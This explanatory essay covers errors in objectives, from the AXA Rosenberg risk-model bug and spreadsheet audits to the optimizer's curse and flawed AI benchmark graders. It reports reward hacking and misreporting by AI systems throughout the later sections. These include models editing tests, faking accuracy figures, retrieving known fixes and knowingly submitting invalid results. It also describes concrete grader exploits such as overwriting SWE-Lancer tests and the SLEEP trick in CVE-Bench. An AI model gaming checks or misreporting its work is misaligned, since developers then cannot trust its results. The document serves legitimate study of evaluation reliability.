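Despite the error, the optimizer kept producing portfolios that the firm could buy. The optimizer still had other controls on risk, according to a letter to clients reported in Finextra's *Axa Rosenberg discovers coding error in risk program*. Nobody knew what a correct portfolio would have earned. Investment returns vary widely for reasons unrelated to any model, and the error was present during the 2008 financial crisis, so it was plausible to blame the market for poor returns. Even after finding the error, the firm told clients that it was extremely difficult to determine whether the error had significantly affected performance.

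A more specific sign was that clients complained their portfolios had too much money in certain industries, a kind of risk the disabled component should have limited. By early 2009, a team in London had begun testing the model because of these complaints, and by August it was close to finding the error. But the common factor risks only partly determined how much a portfolio held in each industry, so the complaints could have had other causes. Few people could have traced the problem further, because only a small group had full access to the code.

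An employee found the error in June 2009 while working on the next version of the risk model. The new version's results differed from the existing version's in ways the employee did not expect, which led the employee to the missing conversion. Two years of investment returns had not revealed the error, probably because it was much harder to know what the returns should look like.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011) describes deliberate concealment. The employee urged an immediate correction, but Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and chairman, who had written the original model, told the staff to keep quiet and wait for the next version. In September, after some employees had admitted the error to the London team, the firm's investment committee approved a change that fixed it for portfolios managed in the United States. Some committee members did not know that they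 were correcting an error. When a director asked about the model's poor performance in October, Rosenberg replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. The firm had fixed the other portfolios too by the time the chief executive learned the truth in late November, but it did not tell clients until April 2010.

The error harmed 608 of the firm's 1,421 client portfolios and cost them about $217 million. A consulting firm estimated that figure by working out how much extra risk each portfolio had probably carried each month and how this had affected its returns. AXA Rosenberg repaid the clients and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg himself paid another $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry (SEC, 2011).

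These were the first enforcement actions to arise from errors in a quantitative investment model, according to the SEC (2012), but that does not mean such errors were rare. The case became public largely because the firm had hidden the error from its clients. A firm that found a similar mistake early and corrected it might never have come to the regulator's attention.

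## How much an error matters, and what optimization does to it

An error rate doesn't measure how much each error matters. The missing conversion at AXA Rosenberg cost investors about $217 million, while many of the wrong references in the Tuck group's spreadsheets had no effect. The likely harm from errors in AI objectives therefore depends on how large an error's effect usually is, and on whether a program searching for the highest score makes that effect larger than it would be if a person read the result.

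### Errors in spreadsheets that people read

The best measurements come from the 25 spreadsheets whose developers helped the Tuck group decide which of 381 issues were errors. Powell and colleagues corrected the 117 confirmed errors one at a time and recorded how much each correction changed what they judged to be the most important result affected.

| Change in the result | Number of errors |
|---|---|
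| None | 47 |
| Less than 10% | 47 |
| 10% to 100% | 15 |
| More than 100% | 4 |
| No percentage possible, because the result had been zero | 4 |

Only 19 of the 117 errors, or about one in six, are known to have changed a result by 10 percent or more. Of the 58 errors that changed an amount rather than a percentage, 24 changed it by less than $10,000, and the largest changed it by more than $100 million.

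These figures involve some judgment. The auditors expected each spreadsheet to have a few key results, but many had hundreds or thousands of results that fed into nothing else. The auditors also did not measure the combined effect of several errors in one spreadsheet.

Powell and colleagues conjecture that developers watch for errors that disturb the key results and usually fix them, but pay less attention to the rest, which would explain why so many errors were harmless. An auditor would then find mostly harmless errors, even if people make plenty of serious ones while building. The conjecture is untested because nobody recorded the errors that these developers had already fixed. If it is right, it applies only where developers know roughly what the results should be.

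The auditors saw no sign that people took more care when more was at stake. One of the best spreadsheets scheduled doctors and nurses at a medical practice, where an error might have given someone two shifts in a row. At a large financial firm, the spreadsheets that calculated tax liabilities in the billions were hard to understand and prone to error.

### From a wrong number to a bad decision

A wrong result does harm only if someone acts on it. Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann (2005), in *Spreadsheet Errors and Decision Making*, asked 45 executives, managers and analysts whether errors had led to losses or bad decisions. Most could describe a case. One large nonprofit had relied for several years on a faulty worksheet that affected contracts worth about $10 million. But nobody suggested that the share of bad decisions was close to the share of spreadsheets with errors.

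The interviews suggested three reasons. Experienced managers may notice when a figure is wildly wrong, and small errors seldom change a decision. Some organizations use spreadsheets to process information without basing particular decisions on them. When a spreadsheet does inform a decision, people combine it with other information and their own judgment. One financial executive called quantitative analysis "the first 75% of a decision".

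The first reason depends on an informal sniff test of the final figures, which 43 of the 45 interviewees used. But one analyst's result passed many sniff tests even though a reference to a blank cell had removed a large part of the analysis. The analyst found the error, worth several million dollars, by "dumb, blind luck" on the night of the presentation to the board. The interviewees also could not report bad decisions they had never traced to an error, so their accounts probably understate the harm.

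A case at a health insurance firm is closer to AI training. The units for prescription pills changed in the firm's database, but not in a spreadsheet that used the data. The mismatch automatically triggered excessive reimbursements, and no manager weighed the figure against other information before the money went out. A training program also acts automatically on the reward it receives, and some errors matter more because it does so after choosing among many attempts.

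### The optimizer's curse

Suppose someone estimates the value of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate. The estimates contain errors but are unbiased, meaning that each would be right on average over many repetitions. The chosen option is still likely to be worth less than its estimate, because choosing the highest estimate favors options that were overestimated as well as options that are good. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse.

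Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, since otherwise the best option would have won. The chosen option's true value is no higher than the best option's. Therefore:

chosen estimate − chosen true value ≥ best option's estimate − best option's true value

The right-hand side averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased. The left-hand side, which is the disappointment, therefore cannot average less than zero.

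How large it is depends on the number of options. Suppose all options have the same true value, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Smith and Winkler calculated the average disappointment for up to ten options, and the same calculation gives the figures for 100 and 1,000:

| Number of options | Average disappointment (standard deviations) |
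|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

With 100 equally good options, the winner therefore looks about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is. This happens because the search picks out one of the largest errors, not because the estimates have got worse.

Searching usually brings some real benefit too, because some options are better than others. Suppose the true values of the 100 options vary as much as the errors do, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the highest will be about 3.5 above the average. On average, half of that advantage is real, so the chosen option is about 1.8 better than a typical one.

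Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate toward its prior expected value, moving noisier estimates further. In this example, the correction halves each estimate's distance from the average. If some estimates are noisier than others, it can change which option wins. If two options' true values come from a distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, an estimate of 4 with an error variance of 3 shrinks to 1, while an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 1 shrinks only to 1.5. Ben-Haim asks where the required probabilities would come from. They are especially hard to supply for an unknown mistake in a formula or grader.

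Selection does not magnify every error. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing an oil field that all use the same estimate of the amount of oil. If the estimate is too high, every plan looks too good, but the best plan may still come first. Similarly, if a cleaning robot's reward function adds ten points to every run by mistake, the reported scores are wrong but the robot should learn the same behavior. If it adds ten points only when the robot bumps into a certain chair, the average score may barely change at first, but the robot may learn to bump into the chair. An error's effect on reported scores is therefore a poor measure of its effect on what a system learns.

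In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) withdrew some of their figures because of an error in their simulation. For three options with true values one standard deviation apart, they had reported an average disappointment of 0.22, but the correct figure was 0.54. The wrong figures match the result of comparing the chosen option's estimate with the true value of the best option instead of its own true value. The two comparisons give the same result when all the options are equal, and the published figure for that case was right. The other figures looked plausible because they fell as the options moved further apart, as they should, but they fell too fast. An outside consultant pointed out the mistake.

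### Portfolios built on estimates

Portfolio optimizers, such as AXA Rosenberg's, use estimates of returns and risks. Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, argued that the main problem with these programs is that they tend to maximize the effects of errors in those estimates. An optimizer favors assets with overestimated returns or underestimated risks. Without constraints, its portfolio can do worse than one that divides the money equally.

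Mark Kritzman called this criticism hype in 2006. He argued that if assets are similar, an error may move a lot of money from one to another, but the portfolio will perform about as well as before, and that if they are very different, a small error will not move much money. Smith and Winkler's corrected figures support part of this argument, since average disappointment falls to 0.21 when the three options are two standard deviations apart.

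Michaud (2019), in *Comment on "Are Optimizers Error Maximizers?"*, tested Kritzman's two examples by simulating portfolios based on 60 months of returns. In the example with eight countries' stock markets, the optimizer would have returned 0.37 per unit of risk with perfect inputs. With estimated inputs it averaged 0.30, less than the 0.35 from an equal split. In the other example, with four very different assets, the optimizer did about as well as an equal split. Michaud runs a company that offers a rival method, and two examples are too few to settle the matter. But the first shows that input errors can outweigh the gains from optimization, even when the assets are similar.

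### One flaw in a thousand

In AI training, a false accept is an overvalued option. Suppose that a grader wrongly accepts one in every 1,000 distinct attempts at a task. A developer who tests the grader on 20 attempts has a 98 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong, and a single attempt has only a 0.1 percent chance of meeting the flaw. But training programs make many attempts. The chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts meets the flaw is:

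1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 5,000 attempts, the chance of finding the flaw is more than 99 percent. The real chance for a given number of attempts may be lower, because one system's attempts resemble each other and 1,000 attempts may include far fewer distinct ones. It may also be much higher, because some systems can look for the flaw. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which an AI system had to train a small model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking program and worked out that the program never opened the model file. It then submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures, which passed.

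Once an attempt exploits the flaw, training can make the exploit common. For example, a system might solve a task properly in 20 percent of its ordinary attempts and, in one attempt in 1,000, use a trick that the grader always accepts. After each round, the developer trains the system to reproduce its accepted attempts in proportion to how often they occurred. The grader accepts the trick five times as often as an ordinary attempt, so the odds of the trick multiply by five each round. Over six rounds, its share of attempts rises from 0.1 percent to 0.5, 2, 11, 38, 76 and then 94 percent.

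This simplified model of training assumes that the system never gets better at solving the task properly. If ordinary attempts started to succeed nearly every time, the trick would lose its advantage and its share would stop growing. False accepts are therefore most dangerous on tasks that a system cannot yet do well. A trick also spreads only if the system can repeat it. If another AI model does the grading and accepts wrong answers at random, the system has no trick to learn, and the false accepts only add noise.

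### When rejecting right answers does harm

False rejects mostly just slow training down. If a grader fails one right answer in ten at random, right answers still score far better on average than wrong ones.

A grader that consistently rejects one kind of right answer distorts what a system learns. If the grader cannot read fractions, the system will learn to write decimals, which is usually harmless. But if the grader runs out of time on careful solutions and fails them, the system will learn to be less careful.

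The worst case is a grader that rejects every right answer and accepts a wrong one. An answer key with the wrong number does this. The key for the medical supply problem, for example, gave a cost of 6, but the cheapest plan costs 4. Training on such a task can reinforce only wrong answers.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested what AI systems do in this situation. They altered tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from public software projects, so that the tests contradicted the written description of what the code should do and a correct repair would fail. They told the systems not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5 still passed 76 percent of the tasks in which they had changed one expected result, and 54 percent of those in which two tests conflicted. Some systems edited the tests, while others wrote code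 that counted how often it had run and changed its answer accordingly.

The experiment did not train a model, but using such tests as a reward would have reinforced these passes. The pass rate depended heavily on the setting. On short programming puzzles with one changed result, GPT-5 passed only 2.9 percent.

### Do more capable systems exploit errors more?

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt were among the first to study this systematically. They wrote nine flawed reward functions for four simulations: road traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment and an Atari game. They trained AI systems of different sizes on the flawed reward functions, then scored the systems' behavior with the ones they considered true.

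In one traffic simulation, an AI system controlled some of the cars joining a highway. The true goal included short commutes, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller models merged their cars into the traffic and slowed it slightly. Larger models stopped their cars on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway didn't have to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the people on the ramp stuck there.

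Under five of the nine flawed rewards, larger models did worse by the true measure, and in four of those the change was sudden. Developers who had tested the traffic reward only on small models would have concluded that it worked. Checking whether the flawed and true rewards generally rose and fell together would not have helped much either, because in most cases they did.

The other four rewards caused no such decline as models grew, so a misspecified objective does not always do harm. But training one system for longer on one of those four eventually lowered its true score. The researchers introduced all nine formulation errors deliberately, so the five-in-nine figure is not an estimate for real reward functions. Some systems also found an accidental implementation error, a bug in the Atari simulator that kept their plane from moving and let them survive without firing a shot.

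Evidence on recent language models is more mixed. Rogero (2026) reviewed it in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. Rogero concluded that more capable models use more sophisticated exploits, but that studies disagree about whether they use them more often.

The clearest evidence that they do comes from Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (June 2026) reports tests on collections of bugs that programmers had already fixed. An AI system could look up the fix online or find it in later versions of the code that came with the task. Jain reran the tests with the later versions removed and internet access mostly blocked. On the harder collection, SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from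 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent.

Scores on a second collection, SWE-bench Multilingual, show how this affected the apparent progress between models:

| Model | Usual conditions | Restricted conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% |

Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by about 15 points under the usual conditions but by only 6 under the restricted ones, so more than half of its apparent improvement depended on access that let it find existing fixes. Blocking the internet also removes legitimate help such as documentation, which may explain some of the drop. GPT models did not show the same increase from one version to the next.

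Opus 4.8 often looked up fixes that it could probably have written itself. An AI auditor judged that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63 percent of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro, or about 55 percent of all tasks. When the model could no longer retrieve fixes, its score fell by only 14 points.

Zhong and colleagues also found that more capable models generally cheated more, but the newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. In Thaman's tests of 13 models, Claude Opus 4.5 completed the most tasks, 88.5 percent, and never used an exploit on the standard versions. OpenAI's o3 completed almost as many but used exploits in 11.8 percent of runs, so ability alone does not explain the difference.

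Training may explain much of it. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models that started from the same base. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from examples, used exploits in 0.6 percent of runs, compared with 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement. Their training also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but the gap is what one would expect if rewards had taught R1-Zero to look for shortcuts.

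Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks while leaving the available exploits unchanged. A typical honest solution took 23 steps instead of 12, and exploit rates rose for all 13 models. The rate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0 to 1.2 percent, and the rate for DeepSeek-R1-Zero rose from 13.9 to 22.3 percent. The increase for Opus is too small to mean much by itself, but the overall pattern fits the idea that models are more likely to use an exploit when the honest solution is hard.

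One study seems to point the other way. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had AI systems write 30 large programs, such as a database and an operating system. The systems could see tests of individual features, but not tests that combined them. Nearly all scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden tests. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking by the gap between the two scores, so by this measure weaker models hacked more.

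But the gap also includes failures that are not exploits. A weak system may build features that work separately but be unable to make them work together, and deliberate exploits were rare in this study. The result therefore does not contradict Jain's. Greater ability seems to make more exploits possible, while training and the difficulty of the task affect whether a system uses them. Most of these models have since been superseded. All the studies examined how systems respond to an exploitable flaw, not how often real objectives contain one.

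### When optimization exposes an error

Optimization can also help developers find mistakes. If a solver returns a plan to make nothing, or a simulated car never leaves the ramp, developers can see that something is wrong with the objective. Without optimization, the error might have remained for years. Rogero recounts how OpenAI traced ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins to a reward that favored them, an error OpenAI might have missed if the favored words had been less odd.

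Developers can often fix a flaw easily once they know about it. The maintainers of SWE-bench have removed the later versions of the code from its tasks. Thaman limited which files the systems could read, protected the checking programs and made the checks stricter. These three changes cut exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 percent of runs, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 83.2 to 82.8 percent.

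A capable system can also report the error. When Zhong and colleagues gave systems a way to stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory tests fell from 54 to 9 percent, and o3's fell from 49 to 12. The option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. These results suggest that some systems cheat partly because they have no other way to finish the task.

These are good reasons not to expect every error to grow until it does damage. But an agent can notice a flaw without reporting it. *BAITBENCH (2026)* gave seven advanced AI agents data analysis tasks with planted shortcuts, and judged 57.1 percent of their runs to be reward hacking. The agents often submitted results they had recognized as invalid. Prompts that stressed valid methods lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

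Developers may not see the odd behavior either. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for more than two months during training. OpenAI found out in July 2026, when the activity caused a crash.

### Errors that nobody notices

People can find an error in an objective when a result looks wrong or when a system exploits the error in an obvious way. The errors most likely to go unnoticed produce behavior that looks competent in places where checking the true result takes a lot of work.

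Zhao and colleagues describe an obvious exploit and a less obvious one. In the first, a system had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. It instead wrote a table of the right outputs for the visible tests, which scored 97 percent on those tests and zero on the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same search had produced a real compiler, which scored 53 percent on the visible tests and 43 percent on the hidden ones. The search kept the table because it used only the visible score. Anyone who opened the file or tried to compile a new program would have seen the problem.

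In the less obvious case, a database passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. It could join two tables and it could group records, but it failed when a request needed both. Its code contained no tricks. A developer could use it for some time before combining the two features, and might then mistake the failure for an ordinary bug instead of a sign that the tests rewarded the wrong thing. Zhao and colleagues found this kind of failure far more often than deliberate exploits.

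Errors can also cause little harm at first. A flawed traffic reward works well enough until a larger model learns to stop its cars, so a test on today's system may be little help in predicting how the next one will behave.

Errors that undervalue something are even harder to find. If a grader rejects a good method, the system learns to avoid it, and developers see only the methods that remain. The workshop that typed 3 instead of 30 for the profit on a bookcase had the same problem. It made no bookcases, so its forecast was correct despite the error. More optimization will not expose such an error, because it makes the system even less likely to produce the answers that would reveal it. Someone has to give the grader good answers that the system no longer produces and check whether it accepts them.

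## Errors measured in AI evaluation code and answer keys

Benchmarks, the sets of tasks developers use to compare AI systems, give more direct evidence about mistakes in AI training objectives than spreadsheets do. People build a grader for every task, many benchmarks are public, and experts have checked some of them more than once.

The same kinds of graders are used to compute training rewards, but it is hard to say whether training tasks contain more or fewer errors than benchmarks. Popular benchmarks have many users who may report errors, while training tasks are mostly private. But a developer can drop a training task that looks broken, whereas changing a benchmark makes old and new scores hard to compare.

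### Tests written for one particular repair

The tasks in SWE-bench come from 12 public Python projects. In each case someone had reported a problem, and a programmer had fixed it and added tests for the fix. An AI system gets the report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Its repair has to pass the new tests without failing any that the old code passed.

The programmers wrote these tests to check their own fixes, often after a discussion that the AI system can't read. One bug report was about a function in scikit-learn, a machine learning library, that ignored its "copy" setting. The hidden test requires a warning with the exact wording the programmers later settled on, so a sensible repair would almost certainly fail. The formulation error came later, when the benchmark's builders took a test that worked as its author intended and treated it as a definition of a correct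 repair.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove flawed tasks. Three software developers rated each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI discarded a task if any of them saw a serious problem. The developers flagged 61.1 percent of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3 percent for vague descriptions. OpenAI discarded 68.3 percent in all.

The share of tasks removed is not an error rate, because a single reviewer's objection was enough to remove a task. If each reviewer had wrongly objected to one sound task in five, this rule would have removed about half of the sound tasks. OpenAI accepted the loss of sound tasks to be surer of the ones it kept. It selected 500 of those as SWE-bench Verified, which the industry adopted as a standard. The best score of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 16 percent on the original set to 33.2 percent on the new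 one. Some of the increase came from the new set's larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

### At least 82 flawed tasks out of 500

By early 2026, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising slowly, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from limits of the AI systems or from flaws in the tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each task that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks reviewed.

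This figure applies only to the 138 audited tasks. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark's 500. The true share of flawed tasks could be higher, since nobody audited the other 362. Few of those can have tests that are impossible to pass, because o3 regularly passed them. But many could have tests that are too lenient, which an audit of failures would not have found.

OpenAI called 49 of the 82 tests narrow, meaning they require details of the original fix that a correct repair doesn't need. One task is to make a diagram tool read the type labels in Python code. The original fix included a helper function called "get_annotation", which the tests load by name, but the task description doesn't mention it. A working repair that uses another name therefore fails before any test runs.

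Another 26 tasks had wide tests, which check for things that the description doesn't ask for. In one case, a programmer had fixed three problems with a mathematical function in a single change. The task description mentioned only one of them, but the tests checked all three, so AI systems often fixed that one and failed. The last seven tasks had other problems.

Some systems passed flawed tests because they had seen the original fixes in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the approximate version of the software that had introduced it. A test like this, used as a training reward, would favor remembering the original fix over writing a good one.

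The 2024 reviewers had passed all 82 of these tasks. They found at most 93 percent of the flawed tasks if all of the roughly 1,160 they rejected were truly flawed, and at most 88 percent if only half were. Both figures are far better than the 60 percent typical of someone checking a spreadsheet alone, but about one in six of the remaining tasks was still flawed because so many were flawed to begin with. The research group Epoch AI also underestimated the error rate. Its *SWE-bench Verified* gives the group's earlier estimate as 5 to 10 percent and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

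### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. *The SWE-bench Reliability Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that this advice lasted less than five months. The best systems' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and OpenAI decided to audit this set too.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that read the instructions, the tests and AI systems' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. In one review of those tasks, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. In another review, five software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimated that about 30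 percent of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Capture-recapture should not be used on these two lists of errors to estimate how many both reviews missed, because the reviews were not independent. The engineers formed a first opinion on their own but could then consult the automated analysis. Both reviews also covered only tasks picked out by the same filter, which left the other 445 unexamined. If one in ten of those is also broken, the total share of broken tasks rises to between 33 and 40 percent.

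OpenAI sorted the problems into four categories. The first two in this table are its new names for narrow and wide tests.

| Category | What is wrong | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Tests insist on details that the instructions don't mention | False reject |
| Underspecified prompt | Instructions leave out something that the tests require | False reject |
| Misleading prompt | Instructions point to the wrong behavior or contradict the tests | False reject |
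| Low-coverage tests | Tests check too little, so an incomplete repair can pass | False accept |

The two reviews disagreed most about the last category. The agents put 4.1 percent of the benchmark (about 30 tasks) in it, and the engineers put 9.4 percent (about 69 tasks). False accepts were therefore the main problem in between 15 and 28 percent of the broken tasks. Both figures may be too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a test that accepts nearly everything produces few of those.

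### Wrong answers in FrontierMath

A wrong answer in a key is a simpler fault than a badly designed test, and a plain implementation error.

Epoch AI built the FrontierMath benchmark with more than 60 mathematicians. Each problem has one definite answer that a program can check, such as a large number, and a typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, and that second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. It compares this rate to the error rates of other major benchmarks.

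In May 2026 Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review. A month later it released a second version. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, which together make up 42 percent of the original 350.

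The first estimate may have been so low because reviewers missed errors. The benchmark had changed in the meantime, so the two figures don't describe quite the same problems. But if the early error rate was anything like 42 percent, the second reviewers had found only about one error in eight. A reviewer who only reads a proposed solution may find each step plausible and miss an error that solving the problem from scratch would reveal. Many reviewers presumably didn't solve the problems themselves, since doing so can take days. The early sample was random, which is the right way to estimate an error rate, but random sampling can't correct for errors that reviewers fail to see.

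Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the mistakes "small but critical errors". Correcting them raised all scores but left the ranking of AI systems mostly unchanged. The top system, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 87 percent on the main set and 88 percent on the hardest problems. If each error made the accepted answer impossible to reach, even a perfect mathematician could have scored only 58 percent on the old version.

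Errors were no more common in the hardest problems. Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 research-level problems (38 percent) and 128 of the other 300 (43 percent). The errors in the research-level problems seem to have been harder to repair, since Epoch AI removed seven of those 50 but only five of the other 300.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. After other researchers complained of errors, Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba checked every question (*HLE-Verified*, 2026). They approved 668 unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689.

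The 1,143 revisions cover 46 percent of the questions, but some changed only the worked solution, which graders don't use. The share of questions whose wording or answer changed can be estimated from AI systems' scores, which cover only questions without images. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 percentage points on the changed questions and 10.0 points on the whole set. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones must be about 10/38 of the total, or 26 percent. The same calculation gives 26 percent for four of the other six AI systems with published results, and 24 and 29 percent for the other two.

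The gains may be somewhat inflated. The reviewers used AI systems' answers as part of their evidence, so the new key could be biased toward answers such systems tend to give.

Some of the corrections are also open to argument. In one method of speeding up a language model, a second model drafts text and the main model accepts or rejects each piece. One of the questions is how often the main model would accept drafts from an identical copy of itself. The original answer was slightly less than always, because the hardware rounds numbers differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always, which is what the theory implies. The original answer is defensible for real computers, so this disagreement is more like the dispute over how Reinhart and Rogoff weighted countries than a slip in a formula.

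### When an AI model does the marking

Omni-MATH contains 4,428 problems from mathematics competitions, and an AI model called Omni-Judge decides whether each answer matches the key. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, had a mathematician read every problem twice. They edited 14.6 percent of the problems, in some cases only to fix formatting. They also marked 5.6 percent as impossible to solve from the information given or impossible to check against a key. One problem is to find the perimeter of a figure that isn't included. GPT-5 asked for the figure, and Omni-Judge marked that response wrong.

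The mathematician did not check whether the answers in the key were right. The researchers found some errors later, when they compared Omni-Judge with a newer judge, GPT-5 mini. The two disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers. Mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and found that the key was wrong or incomplete in 11. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs, in which the largest number is 3. But 9 and 2 also work, because 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 and 9² + 2² = 85, which is 5 × 17. GPT-5 had found a general rule that covers all the pairs, but GPT-5 mini marked its answer wrong because the instructions were to treat the key as correct.

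Apart from such errors in the problems and the key, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4 percent of the disagreements, usually because it failed to recognize that two expressions were equal. It once rejected a correct answer because of how a fraction was simplified. Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place when GPT-5 mini graded the answers, and one system's score on the hardest problems differed by 12 points depending on the judge. A training reward from Omni-Judge would have penalized correct answers in an unfamiliar form, most often on the hard problems, where a system has the most to learn.

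### Graders that pass wrong work

Audits that begin with failures are bad at finding false accepts. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, looked for both false accepts and false rejects. They wrote a checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, chosen to cover a range of skills. In seven, a passing result did not reliably mean that the agent had succeeded. Seven of the ten had tasks that an agent could pass without the skill being tested, or could not pass at all.

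τ-bench tests customer service agents, and 38 percent of its airline tasks are requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The grader checks that the booking records are the same afterwards. An agent that does nothing at all therefore passes all of these, for a total score of 38 percent, ahead of a real agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35. The check probably seemed reasonable to whoever wrote it, since a proper refusal does leave the records unchanged.

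SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the files without knowing the password. It could replace each test with a statement that 1 equals 1 and score 100 percent without doing any of the work. KernelBench checked fast numerical code by running it on random inputs, but it varied only the numbers and never the size or layout of the data, which overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

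The team behind CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites, used the checklist on its own grader. One type of attack hides a command that makes the database pause. The grader checked for this attack by looking for the word SLEEP in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in its request, even if the database never paused. This flaw alone inflated scores by 32.5 percent.

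One of the errors that Zhu and colleagues measured made scores too low rather than too high. OSWorld has agents carry out tasks on real websites, and the sites had changed since its builders wrote the grader. The changes broke 13 of the 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser and lowered the best open agent's score by 28 points. A spreadsheet can go out of date in the same way if someone types in a tax rate and the rate later changes.

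### Code that passes but that nobody would use

A test can also work as planned and still measure too little. In August 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported on 18 tasks from two large public software projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human programmers' tests in 38 percent of its attempts. METR's staff read 15 of the model's submissions closely and judged that none was ready to use without changes.

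Four of those 15 had passed all the tests, but one of them didn't do its main job properly. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring a passing submission up to standard. The original programmers had taken 1.3 hours to do a whole task, so the submissions were still useful. But the sample is very small, and METR's staff were judging other people's projects.

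METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a larger study with better judges. Four programmers who maintain projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed some of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had accepted, and approved only 68 percent. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests.

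Some of the rejected repairs failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but many were only badly written, so it would be wrong to call half of all passes false accepts. Passing a badly written repair is a grading error only if the developer wanted more than working code. For a developer who wants code that a project can maintain for years, the tests leave out much of what matters, and training a system on them does not reward it. The newest system in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of these faults.

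### What the rates have in common

| Benchmark | What the auditors examined | Faulty share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 tasks, which o3 often failed | At least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 tasks, which a filter had flagged | 27% to 34% |
| FrontierMath | The full set of 350 problems | 42% |
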